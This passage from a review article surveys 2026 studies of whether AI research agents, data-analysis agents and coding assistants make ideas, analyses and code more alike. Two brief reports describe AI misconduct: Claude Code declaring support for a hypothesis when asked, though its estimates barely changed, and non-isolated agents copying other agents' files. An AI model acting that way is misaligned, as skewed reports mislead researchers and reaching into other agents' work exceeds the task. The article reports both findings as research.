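| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
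| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's frequent keywords | 28.5% | 36.5% |

Breadth is the average embedding distance between two ideas, or two papers, from the same area. Distance from the starting papers is the distance between an idea's embedding and the average embedding of its five starting papers. The human figure uses later papers that cite at least one of the five. For keyword coverage, Tang and Yang listed the most common 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year, then checked how many of them appeared in the ideas and in the later papers.

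Of these measures, breadth is the closest to collective diversity, and the agents' breadth was 7.5% lower than people's. The other gaps are harder to interpret. The agents started from all five papers, while a scientist may cite one of them only for a laboratory technique and write about something else, so some difference in distance is unsurprising. Keyword coverage is higher for ideas on popular topics, and an original idea about a neglected subject would not raise it. Low coverage may therefore mean that the agents' ideas differed from what the field was working on, rather than that they were narrow.

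Agents' ideas were narrower than people's papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were broader by 0.008, which is too little to distinguish from no difference. Even in mathematics, the agents stayed closer to their starting papers than people did and covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

Combining frameworks or models made the ideas somewhat more varied. Two ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average, and two from different models were 0.570 apart. Both figures are a little over a third of the way from the agents' average to the human average.

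Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea with its starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas addressed a question that was missing from those papers, but 90.4% proposed a method that was missing from them. For example, one model started from five papers about finding connections between distant points in a network. Under the five frameworks, it proposed five techniques for the same problem: PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN, AdaptiveWalk-GNN and GraphMamba.

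Four of the five models were small by current standards, with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The one larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest ideas, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. But it accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all based on papers from 2022, so its result is weak evidence about larger models.

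Published papers are also an imperfect match for raw ideas. A paper describes a project after months of failed experiments, unexpected data and reviewers' objections, and its authors may have started with a much more ordinary plan. Those months could make projects more different from one another, but reviewers could also push them toward what a field expects. In a fairer test, scientists would write proposals from the same five papers before doing any of the work.

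### A preference for combining existing work

A set of ideas can be narrow because it repeats topics or because it repeats a way of thinking. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found a strong case of the second in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and used a language model to identify four to eight earlier studies that probably led to each paper. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and proposed a research idea. Another model sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

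Only 12.1% of the human ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. Two ideas drawn at random from the same model would therefore both have this motivation 22% to 41% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for two human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. The variety of motivations was equivalent to having about six equally common kinds for the human ideas and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models' ideas.

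People changed one part of an existing method more often than the models did. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to a single sentence, "replace" was the main operation in 9% of human ideas and under 1% of ideas from the two models they examined this way. "Integrate" was the main operation in 2% of human ideas and 34% of the models' ideas. When the two models were given the same earlier studies, their ideas were also more similar to each other than either was to the human idea.

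A model can have this tendency and still produce good individual ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above the human papers for identifying a precise obstacle, but its ideas still leaned toward connecting and combining. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that started from a missing connection rose from 50% to 71% when the model reasoned before answering. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts moved their ideas slightly further from the human pattern.

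The experiment's set-up may exaggerate the preference. Chen and colleagues prompted the models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages combining the papers, whereas the human authors may have started from a failed experiment or a colleague's remark. The preference persisted under other wordings of the prompt, but every version included a group of related papers.

Whether a model works from the same papers or different ones can affect how varied its ideas are. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had models generate several ideas from each set of eight papers. Ideas from the same set were 6% to 18% less varied than ideas generated from the topic alone. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, however, four of their five ways of selecting papers produced ideas that were 10%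 to 18% more varied than those generated without papers. Laboratory members who all give an agent the same reading list may therefore get a narrower range of ideas than members who each supply their own.

Shared reading probably does not explain most of Tang and Yang's result, because most of the pairs they compared came from different sets of starting papers. Each area had at least 20 sets.

### When each agent gets its own topic

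In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how much agents knew about their field and whether they could choose their own topic. They gave agents the literature from four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Their diversity score falls when similar proposals share a problem, motivation, approach or research plan.

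In the area of machine learning systems, agents running on Qwen3.8-27B scored 32% when given only the area's name and definition. Giving each agent its own topic raised the score to 74%, compared with 85% for the human papers. This restriction made the group more varied because agents that chose freely had tended to choose the same things.

No group of agents reached the human score in any of the four areas, though one group came within half a percentage point in one area. That comparison probably favors the agents, because the score compares each document with its nearest neighbors, which are usually closer in a larger collection. There were 5,188 human papers in that area but only 300 proposals in each group.

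Reviewers gave their lowest ratings to proposals with no human counterpart, so the greater variety is not evidence that agents had found good ideas that people had missed. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers for expected success, on a scale from 0 to 100, without knowing which were which. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47, proposals that overlapped with a human paper averaged 54, and the papers averaged about 71. But the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings, and nobody carried out the proposals to see whether they worked.

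### Choosing how to analyze data

A researcher with a question and a dataset still has many decisions to make. In an earlier study, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, partly because the teams chose different countries, years, measures of immigration and statistical models.

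In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same question 20 times each and compared the runs with 20 of the human teams, picked at random. A specification is one complete set of choices that produces an estimate.

| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average specifications per team or run | 16 | 18 | 53 |
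| Median overlap between two specifications | about 0.45 | 0.70 | about 0.45 |
| Largest group of identical specifications | 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Teams or runs that used one particular 13-country sample | 25% | 30% | 50% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex used as wide a variety of methods as people did, and that Claude Code used a wider one. Codex ran about as many specifications as people did, and Claude Code ran about three times as many. But these counts measure how much work an agent did rather than how different the results were, because an analyst can produce 50 specifications by making tiny changes to one.

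The overlap figures are more informative. Overlap is the number of choices that two specifications share, divided by the number that at least one of them makes, so identical specifications score 1. Codex's specifications were clearly less varied than the human teams', while Claude Code's were about as varied. The two agents' specifications also overlapped more with each other (0.55) than with the human teams' (0.45 for Codex and 0.38 for Claude Code). The research ideas that Chen and colleagues studied showed the same pattern.

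Both agents narrowed the choice of countries. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published analysis, and only 10% included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams. Claude Code was broader in other respects. For example, 90% of its plans proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, which none of the human plans mentioned. This check makes each plan broader, but it adds less variety across plans because nearly all of them include it.

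The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and in all three groups most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When asked for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 without that request, although its estimates barely changed.

This was only one question. The agents could also search the web, where the earlier teams' study was already available, so they may have taken some of their methods from it.

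In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found a similar mixture of variety and uniformity in finance. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market, along with six questions adapted from a study of 164 human teams. One question was whether trading volume had changed. Agents could defensibly measure volume in either dollars or shares. Those that used dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that used shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year.

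Yet all 150 agents answered by fitting a trend line to the data. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, as 58% of the human teams had done. Gao and Xiao suggest that they may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year in their instructions.

Errors do not seem to explain all of the disagreement among AI agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets and had an AI auditor check each one. The auditor rejected a third of them, and the rest still reached conflicting conclusions. Valid analyses can also differ by accident. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), the order in which a program sorted tied records changed which ones it treated as a person's or event's first occurrence, which can change the resulting number without any disagreement about method.

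### Why the findings differ

The stage of work may explain much of the contrast. Textbooks describe many ways to analyze a dataset, and good practice is to try several. An agent asked for one research idea has no similar reason to offer ten. Tang and Yang recorded one idea per run, while a single Claude Code run in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment could include as many as 107 specifications. If the agents had reported only the preferred analysis from each run, they might have looked much less varied.

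Tang and Yang's data fit this explanation, since their agents usually kept the question and changed the method. But a method only had to be missing from five papers to count as new, so thousands of agents could have proposed the same one.

The results also seem further apart than they are because the studies measured diversity differently. Tang and Yang's agents were less varied than people when measured by embedding distance. Codex was as varied as people by the number of specifications, but less varied by the overlap between specifications. Embeddings of the immigration reports might have missed the analytical differences altogether, because the reports all had the same subject.

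Differences between models also matter. Tang and Yang mainly used small models, while Alizadeh and colleagues used leading commercial agents. Size cannot fully explain the differences, because Chen and colleagues found the preference for combining existing work in models of very different sizes, and Codex and Claude Code differed sharply on the same task. Training can also change the range of ideas a model produces, as *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports for a model with 8 billion parameters.

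*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) evaluated agents that proposed signals for investment research, saw how well those signals performed, and revised them over several rounds. Two GPT models kept proposing fairly different signals, with average correlations of 0.31 and 0.37 within a round. Two other models had correlations of 0.54 and 0.62, and in later rounds they increasingly made small changes to signals that already worked. Testing ideas therefore does not always lead an agent away from its first approach. Runs with less similar signals tended to score higher, but the benchmark directly rewarded variety by limiting how similar accepted signals could be.

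Limiting agents' choices can make their work more varied or less varied. Zhong and colleagues' agents became more varied when they could no longer choose their own topics, because the experimenters assigned them varied topics. Gao and Xiao's instructions may have reduced variety by steering every agent toward a trend line. The immigration study fixed the question and data but still allowed many reasonable analyses. Agents asked for a research idea have far more options, but they may return to the same few unless the task directs them elsewhere.

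### Whether many runs amount to many views

A researcher who sees 150 agents reach different estimates might treat them as 150 independent experts and average the results. That would be a mistake if the agents share errors. Suppose each estimate equals the truth plus an error common to all the runs and an error specific to that run. If *ρ* is the common error's share of the total error variance, averaging *n* runs is worth as much as averaging

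*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With *ρ* = 0.3, an invented value, 20 runs are worth about 3.0 independent estimates and 150 runs about 3.3. However many runs the researcher adds, they never exceed 1/*ρ*, or 3.3.

The spread among the runs does not measure *ρ*, because a shared error shifts every estimate by the same amount. If a trend line were the wrong method for Gao and Xiao's data, all 150 agents would make that mistake, however much they disagreed about everything else. Human teams also share errors, since many learned from the same textbooks, so 73 teams do not provide 73 independent views either. But the human teams in the finance study used more than one basic method.

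Using several models can reveal choices that repeated runs of one model would miss. Among Gao and Xiao's agents, 87% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation to measure how predictable prices were, while all of those on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio, another standard measure. A researcher who ran only Opus agents would have seen no disagreement about the measure. To measure trading volume, 34 of 35 Codex agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude Code agents.

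*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) also reports that different AI analysts complemented one another. Together they flagged 55 published findings as sensitive to analytical choices, of which 41 were each flagged by only one analyst. But repeated runs of one analyst might also flag different findings, so the low overlap does not prove that the analysts had different perspectives.

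Adding models seems to help less with hypotheses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked models to extend published papers on AI in materials science. Ten hypotheses from one model were equivalent to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models were equivalent to 3.6. Organizing several agents on the same model into a team did not clearly widen the range of ideas either. In *rTaste* (2026), which tested recent models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, teams proposed better-designed experiments than a single agent did, but the kinds of experiment were much the same.

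Agents can also lose what independence they have by reading one another's work. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that were not isolated found other agents' files and copied them. In the main experiment, written reviews from other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change a measure but left the overall spread almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had used autocorrelation, 71% switched to the variance ratio, the measure those reports used. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Estimates often became much closer among agents that ended up with the same measure, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation rather than to any new reason for preferring one analysis.

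## What programmers did after AI assistants spread

Public code records years of work that programmers chose to do, before and after AI assistants spread, whereas experiments usually last hours and use tasks set by researchers. But nobody randomly assigned these programmers to use AI, so it is harder to tell what AI caused.

Different programmers' code has become more alike in several ways in the records, even though individual programmers who use AI try more libraries and languages than before.

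### Contest entries with similar code

Kaggle is a website that runs machine learning contests, many with cash prizes. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem with the same data, so differences between entries mostly reflect how people chose to solve it. Burtch collected 61,565 public Python programs that 28,926 people submitted to 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026. To keep copying from distorting the results, Burtch left out near-duplicates and programs that contestants had openly copied from others, then compared only each person's last entry before the deadline.

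Burtch used the two measures described earlier. The one that counts code fragments tracks the literal code, and the one from a code search system by the company Voyage AI tracks the approach a program takes. The table gives the average distances for the 25 artificial programs that Burtch built to check the measures.

| Pair of programs | Distance in literal code | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
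| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Real entries differ in many more ways than these programs did, so the second measure may be a rougher guide to approach in practice.

Burtch summarized each contest with two measures. The first is the average distance between entries, the same kind of measure as in the earlier experiments. The second is the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the entries vary in. It would be 10 if the variation were spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lay in one.

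To see whether the trend changed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Burtch fitted the equation

*y* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*t* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*P* + *β*<sub>3</sub>*tP*,

where *t* is the number of months since the release and *P* is 0 before it and 1 after it. The slope before the release is *β*<sub>1</sub>, and *β*<sub>3</sub> is the change in slope, so the slope afterward is *β*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>3</sub>.

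| Measure | Level at release | Monthly slope before | Change in slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal code, average distance | 0.777 | 0.0000 | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) |
| Approach, average distance | 0.556 | 0.0005 | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Literal code, effective rank | 33.5 | 0.050 | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) |
| Approach, effective rank | 25.2 | −0.004 | 0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

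Literal code became more alike on both measures. The distance fell by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to about 0.07 by the spring of 2026, or 9% of the distance when ChatGPT was released. Approaches showed no significant increase in similarity on either measure.

That does not show that approaches stayed equally varied. For average distance, the interval for approach includes −0.0017, so approaches could have converged as fast as literal code did. Effective rank gives better evidence, because even the largest decline in its interval for approach is much smaller than the decline in literal code. When Burtch replaced Voyage's model with one from Cohere, the interval for average distance ran from −0.0011 to 0.0018, which also excludes a decline as steep as literal code's. Approaches therefore probably converged less than literal code, and perhaps not at all.

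The programs converged mainly in their routine parts. Variable names, library names and the functions that load, rearrange and plot data became more alike, while calls to machine learning algorithms did not. Entries that were already conventional converged most, and the most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before.

To test whether this pattern came only from an influx of beginners who relied on AI, Burtch looked just at people who had entered a contest before ChatGPT existed and compared each person's later entries with their earlier ones. By the first half of 2026, their literal code was 0.032 closer to that of other contestants, while the similarity of their approaches had hardly changed (0.002).

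### The number 42

The clearest change was in the choice of seed, the arbitrary starting number for a random process, which hardly anyone thinks about. The joke number 42 was already common before AI assistants spread, and by May 2026, 91.9% of the Kaggle entries that set a seed used it at least once.

Burtch's text and table give different rates for this change. According to the text, the share rose by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and 0.92 afterward. In the table, 0.918 is *β*<sub>3</sub>, the change in slope, so the later slope is 0.315 + 0.918 = 1.23 points a month. The table fits the data better. The share was about 42% at ChatGPT's release, and 41 months at 1.23 points a month would bring it to 93%, close to the observed figure, while 0.92 points a month would bring it to only 80%. The monthly increase therefore roughly quadrupled rather than tripled.

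Ordinary machine learning projects changed in much the same way. Burtch sampled 19,938 of them from GitHub and found that in early 2026, more than 70% of the files that set a seed used 42. This share may slightly overstate the change, because a file that sets several seeds counts if any of them is 42, and AI assistants may write code that sets more seeds.

A random seed is a good example of a delegated default. Someone who asks an assistant for a program that predicts house prices is unlikely to mention the seed, so the assistant chooses it. If thousands of people do this, they end up with the same seed even if their prediction methods have nothing in common.

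### How much of the change AI explains

The trend changed around November 2022, but AI was not necessarily the cause, since contest topics also changed and new libraries became standard. After adjustment for each contest's subject, size and prize, most of the decline in the effective rank of literal code remained, at −0.13 a month.

Burtch also tried to detect AI use directly by training a classifier to recognize comments written by language models. Comments are notes in a program that the computer ignores, and Burtch had removed them before measuring similarity. On contests the classifier had not seen, it flagged 1.7% of programs from before 2022 and 87% to 96% of programs written by models. The share of Kaggle entries it flagged rose from about 1% to 17% by mid-2026.

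Among one person's entries in the same contest, an entry at the top of the classifier's scale was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than one at the bottom. This supports the idea that AI spreads the number, but it explains little of the increase. The share of entries flagged rose by 16 points, which would account for a 2-point increase in the use of 42 (16 × 12.5%), but the share using 42 ended up about 37 points above its earlier trend.

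Much of the gap could come from AI use that the classifier misses. Contestants can delete or rewrite an assistant's comments, so Burtch treats the flagged share as a lower bound. Some people may also have picked up 42 from other contestants' AI-written programs, in which case AI would have affected people who did not use it. The data cannot separate these possibilities from causes unrelated to AI.

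One result from the same classifier complicates Burtch's main conclusion. In contests where the share of flagged entries was 10 percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower in literal code and 0.009 lower in approach. The smaller association is still statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). The share of flagged entries was not significantly associated with the effective rank of approaches.

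This weaker link is compatible with the flat trend in approach. If the link were causal, a 16-point rise in flagged entries would reduce the distance in approach by about 0.014 over the whole period, or 0.0003 a month, which is far too small for the trend analysis to detect. But the link may not be causal, because some contests have an obvious standard method and people may be more willing to give those to an assistant. Burtch's adjustments for subject and prize would only partly correct for this.

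### Names in ordinary projects

Contest entries are an unusual kind of program. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied a much wider range of projects on GitHub, but looked only at how programmers name functions, parameters and variables. They measured 27 features, such as the length of names and whether people write load_data or loadData. Then they calculated the average distance in naming style between projects started in the same language and the same quarter.

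For Python, this distance fell from 1.389 in early 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of about 20%. Names also became more alike in the newest projects in the other five languages, but the trends differed. JavaScript names had converged in earlier years and then diverged again, and TypeScript names had been growing more varied before they started to converge. Something other than AI must have caused those earlier changes, and it could have contributed to the recent decline too.

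Tamura and Tsugawa also compared projects from September 2025 that had at least one change description mentioning ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek with projects that had none. The projects that mentioned these tools used longer names and followed each language's usual style more often. In Python, 80% of their function names used the underscore style, compared with 73% in other projects. In TypeScript, where the capital-letter style is the norm, the figures were 74% and 61%. If AI is responsible, it seems to be strengthening each language's convention instead of imposing one style everywhere.

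These mentions are a poor guide to who used AI. Many programmers never mention their assistant, while a project that builds something on top of ChatGPT would count even if people wrote all its code. The age of the projects may also matter. Tamura and Tsugawa analyzed the code as it stood when they collected it, so a project from 2023 had had years to develop and one from 2025 only months.

Programmers still chose names similar to their collaborators'. In five of the six languages, projects had more similar names if their owners had worked on the same project than if they were connected only through other people. This was true even among the most recent projects, so widely used AI assistants have not erased the naming habits that programmers pick up from one another.

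### Choices that people specify and choices that they delegate

Burtch attributes the Kaggle results to the division of work described earlier, in which choices that people leave to the model converge on its defaults while those they specify stay varied.

The same assistant could have such different effects depending on how many programmers leave the choice to it. Suppose programmers choose equally among ten options when they decide for themselves, and the assistant always picks the same one. Without AI, two randomly chosen programmers pick the same option 10% of the time. If a tenth of programmers leave the choice to the assistant, that rises to 11%. If nine-tenths do, it rises to 83%.

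The hypothesis fits the finding that data loading converged and algorithms did not, but Burtch proposed it to interpret that finding and had no access to the contestants' prompts. Another explanation fits about as well. The algorithm affects a contestant's score, so contestants have a reason to try several and keep whichever works on their version of the problem. They have no such reason to vary variable names, which don't affect the score. On this explanation, variety persists where results give people feedback, regardless of who or what makes the first suggestion.

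The numbers that programs pass to functions, such as how many rounds to train a model for, did not become more alike. This does not fit well with a simple version of the delegation hypothesis, because contestants probably leave many of these numbers to the assistant at first. They may then adjust them to improve their scores, which would fit the feedback explanation better. Researchers could test the two explanations by collecting prompts along with finished programs, then checking whether choices left unspecified in the prompts converge even when they affect the score.

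Under either explanation, approaches on Kaggle should stay unusually varied, because contestants want to beat one another and a public leaderboard quickly shows whether an idea works. Some features of Kaggle encourage similar approaches, such as the example programs that everyone can read. Contestants also decide whether to publish their code, and those with a winning idea may keep it private, so the public entries could differ from the rest.

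Burtch expects approaches to converge more where people have less reason to stand out. Besides bug fixes, such work could include a company's routine software, which has no leaderboard, so a standard design that works is good enough. Users who believe the model knows better may also accept its strategy, even on important problems.

Coding agents may extend this, because their users often describe only a goal. If so, the default recommendations of agents such as Claude Code would influence the choice of approach more than those of the assistants that most Kaggle contestants used. None of these predictions has been tested directly in finished software.

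### Programmers who tried more tools

While code was becoming more alike, programmers who used AI were also trying new things. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions. They applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) that 160,097 developers made on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

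The researchers then compared each American developer's work across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits and 2.7% more combinations of libraries that were new to the developer. The increase in new combinations was about the same when they counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so AI suggestions of obscure packages do not explain it. Experienced developers accounted for nearly all the gains, even though newer ones used AI more.

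Comparing developers with themselves removes constant differences, such as talent, but not the effect of a new job or project that leads someone to use AI and unfamiliar libraries in the same quarter. Random errors in detecting AI would make the estimated effect too small, as Daniotti and colleagues point out, but errors related to the outcome could make it too large. For instance, if code that uses a new library tends to follow the library's tutorial, and the classifier mislabels tutorial code as AI-written, measured AI use and the use of new libraries would rise together even if AI had no effect.

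In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) found a much larger increase with coding agents. They tracked 5,346 GitHub users for 28 months and dated each person's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that listed Claude as a co-author. The main group adopted it between April and September 2025. The comparison group adopted it in the following months and served as a comparison only until then.

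In the month they adopted an AI assistant, developers used 2.5 more programming languages than the comparison predicted. The increase fell to 1.2 languages a month later and 0.7 the month after that, then faded toward zero by the second half of the year. About 1.2 of the languages in the first month were ones the developer had not used since at least the start of 2024.

Quispe and Xu explain this with a simple model. A programmer takes on a project in an unfamiliar language only if it is worth more than the trouble of working in that language. Older assistants helped mostly with languages that people could already read. An agent reduces that trouble by writing the code itself, so a project too small to justify learning a language can still be worthwhile if it is valuable enough to justify directing and checking the agent. A Python programmer may deliver a program in Rust without having learned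 Rust.

The increase of 2.5 languages a month is large relative to the average of 0.9 before adoption, but that average counts months with no public activity as zero. In months when these developers wrote any public code, they had used 2.9 languages. Part of the increase may therefore come from inactive developers starting to publish code again. The developers' commits rose by 35 in the month of adoption, from an average of about 11.

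Voluntary adoption is a bigger problem, as Quispe and Xu acknowledge. Someone who decides to build a phone app in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that reason, and the new language and the first Claude commit then appear together even if the person would have built the app anyway. When Quispe and Xu removed every commit that listed Claude as a co-author, the increase in the first month was still 1.7 languages. They take this as evidence that they were not simply counting the agent's output. It is also what one would expect if developers had started new projects that month for reasons of their own, so the check does not settle whether the agent caused the expansion. (GitHub, which sells a competing assistant, employs Xu and hosted Quispe as a research associate.)

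Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provides better evidence of cause. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian GitHub users with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing access reduced Italians' use of new programming languages by 8.4% and their output of code by 6.4%.

The ban applied to everyone in Italy at once, so it did not depend on who wanted to use AI or which project they were starting. Some people could have got around it with a VPN or other AI models, but Bonabi and colleagues argue that this had little effect on the results. Because the ban affected only one country, however, anything else that happened to Italian programmers in those weeks would look like an effect of the ban. Some programmers may also have put off trying a new language until ChatGPT came back, in which case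 the ban mostly delayed them. The result also concerns a chatbot from 2023 and may not hold for agents that write whole programs.

In all three studies, the amount of work and the range of tools rose or fell together. Someone who writes more code will usually use more tools, even if they are no more adventurous. In Daniotti and colleagues' estimates, new library combinations rose slightly less than commits did, which suggests that developers experimented more because they wrote more code. AI may still have caused them to write more.

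### Breadth for each person and diversity across the group

These studies measure different kinds of variety, so their results do not contradict one another.

| Study | What changed | Kind of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Burtch | Literal code in the same contest became more alike, with no clear change in approach | Collective diversity |
| Tamura and Tsugawa | Names in new projects became more alike | Collective diversity |
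| Daniotti and colleagues | Developers who used more AI tried more new library combinations | Individual breadth |
| Quispe and Xu | Developers used more languages when they adopted Claude Code | Individual breadth |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Developers used fewer new languages when they lost ChatGPT | Individual breadth |

Each person can use more tools while the group uses fewer, as in the earlier example of four developers who all ended up with the same two libraries. The last three studies don't show whether that happened, because they count how many tools each developer added without comparing which ones.

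In the first preprint of their study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) claimed that AI expanded the "global frontier" of library combinations as well as each individual's, and that this contradicted Doshi and Hauser's finding of a collective loss. The main text of the published article no longer includes this claim. Even if it were correct, it would not show that programmers' choices had become more varied overall, because one developer can be the first in the world to combine two libraries while a thousand others switch to the same popular pair.

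When developers each use more tools, their toolkits can also overlap more, even without shared advice. If there are 30 languages and each developer picks three at random, two developers will have 0.3 languages in common on average, or about 5% of all the languages the pair uses. If each picks six, they will have 1.2 in common, or about 11%. Researchers who found more overlap after AI assistants arrived would need to account for this before attributing the increase to the assistants' recommendations.

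### Whether packages have become more concentrated

To test the fear that everyone will depend on the same few packages, researchers need another measure, the share of all package use that goes to the most popular ones. No study of AI assistants appears to have compared that share before and after the assistants spread.

The closest evidence is in Burtch's appendix. Among the parts of contest entries that converged, library names converged fastest, with the average distance between entries falling by 0.0031 a month. That distance had been stable at about 0.85 before ChatGPT, so this rate implies a decline of roughly 15% by the spring of 2026. People in the same contest were evidently choosing more similar sets of libraries. But this evidence covers only machine learning contests, and the measure gives extra weight to rare libraries, so it does not show how much the use of leading packages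 grew.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) reports what looks like contrary evidence. The study covered 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, that five coding agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. The agents used 3,988 different external packages, which seems far more varied than the 32 to 39 libraries that each model used in Twist and colleagues' test with 525 small tasks.

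Most of the difference may come from the projects. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new package to a project's official list, so the agents mostly used packages that somebody had already chosen. The total also covers 1,832 projects in four programming languages, and a larger collection will contain more packages however the agents choose. A few packages still dominated. React appeared in 36% of the TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests that brought in any external package, and the testing tool pytest appeared in 42% of the Python ones. Twist and Zhang had no comparable sample of human work, so they could not tell whether agents concentrate package use more than people do.

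Package use was heavily concentrated. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) reports that across 16,887 GitHub projects, a few packages were very widely used and many others were rare. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) also describes success in open-source software as highly concentrated. Neither finding shows whether concentration has changed over time. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* predicts that concentration could get worse if developers move to the libraries that models handle best.

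*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates that the yearly growth of new packages on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, sped up by about 18 percentage points (measured in logarithms) after coding agents arrived in early 2025. This could give programmers more real alternatives, or it could add many packages that almost nobody installs while most software still relies on the same few.

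A better test would look only at new projects, because old ones tend to keep the packages they started with. For example, researchers could track the chance that two new projects of the same type use the same database library, from before 2022 to the present. Comparing projects that relied heavily on AI with similar ones that did not would help separate the effect of AI from the tendency of popular packages to become more popular.

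## What startups and scientists did after AI assistants spread

Founders and scientists have to choose a problem as well as a way to solve it, whereas programmers usually know what a program is for before they ask an assistant how to write it. If AI advice made founders and scientists choose more similar problems, some products might go unbuilt and some questions unstudied, which would matter more than thousands of programs using the same random seed.

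Researchers have measured the similarity of startup ideas on only one website, with conflicting results. They have studied the topics of scientific papers on a much larger scale, but mostly without knowing who took advice from AI.

### Startup ideas on Product Hunt

*Does Generative AI Make Startup Ideas Alike?* (Cheng and Gao, 2026) examined 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software products and visitors vote on them. The share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release, according to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies. The drop was largest in categories where generative AI could more easily help people come up with ideas.

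The review does not name those categories or explain how Cheng and Gao defined "distinctive", and the definition could make a big difference. Suppose a launch counts as distinctive if no other launch closely resembles it. The share will then fall as launches become more numerous, even if founders draw their ideas from the same range as before. According to Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, launches on Product Hunt rose by 40% in a year, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. If every launch starts with a 25% chance of having no close match, 40% more launches would reduce that chance to

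0.25<sup>1.4</sup> = 14%.

Growth alone could therefore produce a larger fall than Cheng and Gao found. This is a worst case, because it assumes all ideas are equally likely to have a match. Growth has less effect if some ideas belong to crowded markets and others to nearly empty ones. Comparing each launch with a fixed number of others would avoid the problem.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite trend in 160,143 launches on the same website. They scored each launch by how rare its combination of tags, such as "Finance" and "E-commerce", was among products launched that day. Combinations became rarer after ChatGPT's release, and the increase was about 4% larger for founders working alone than for teams. The gains then gradually faded.

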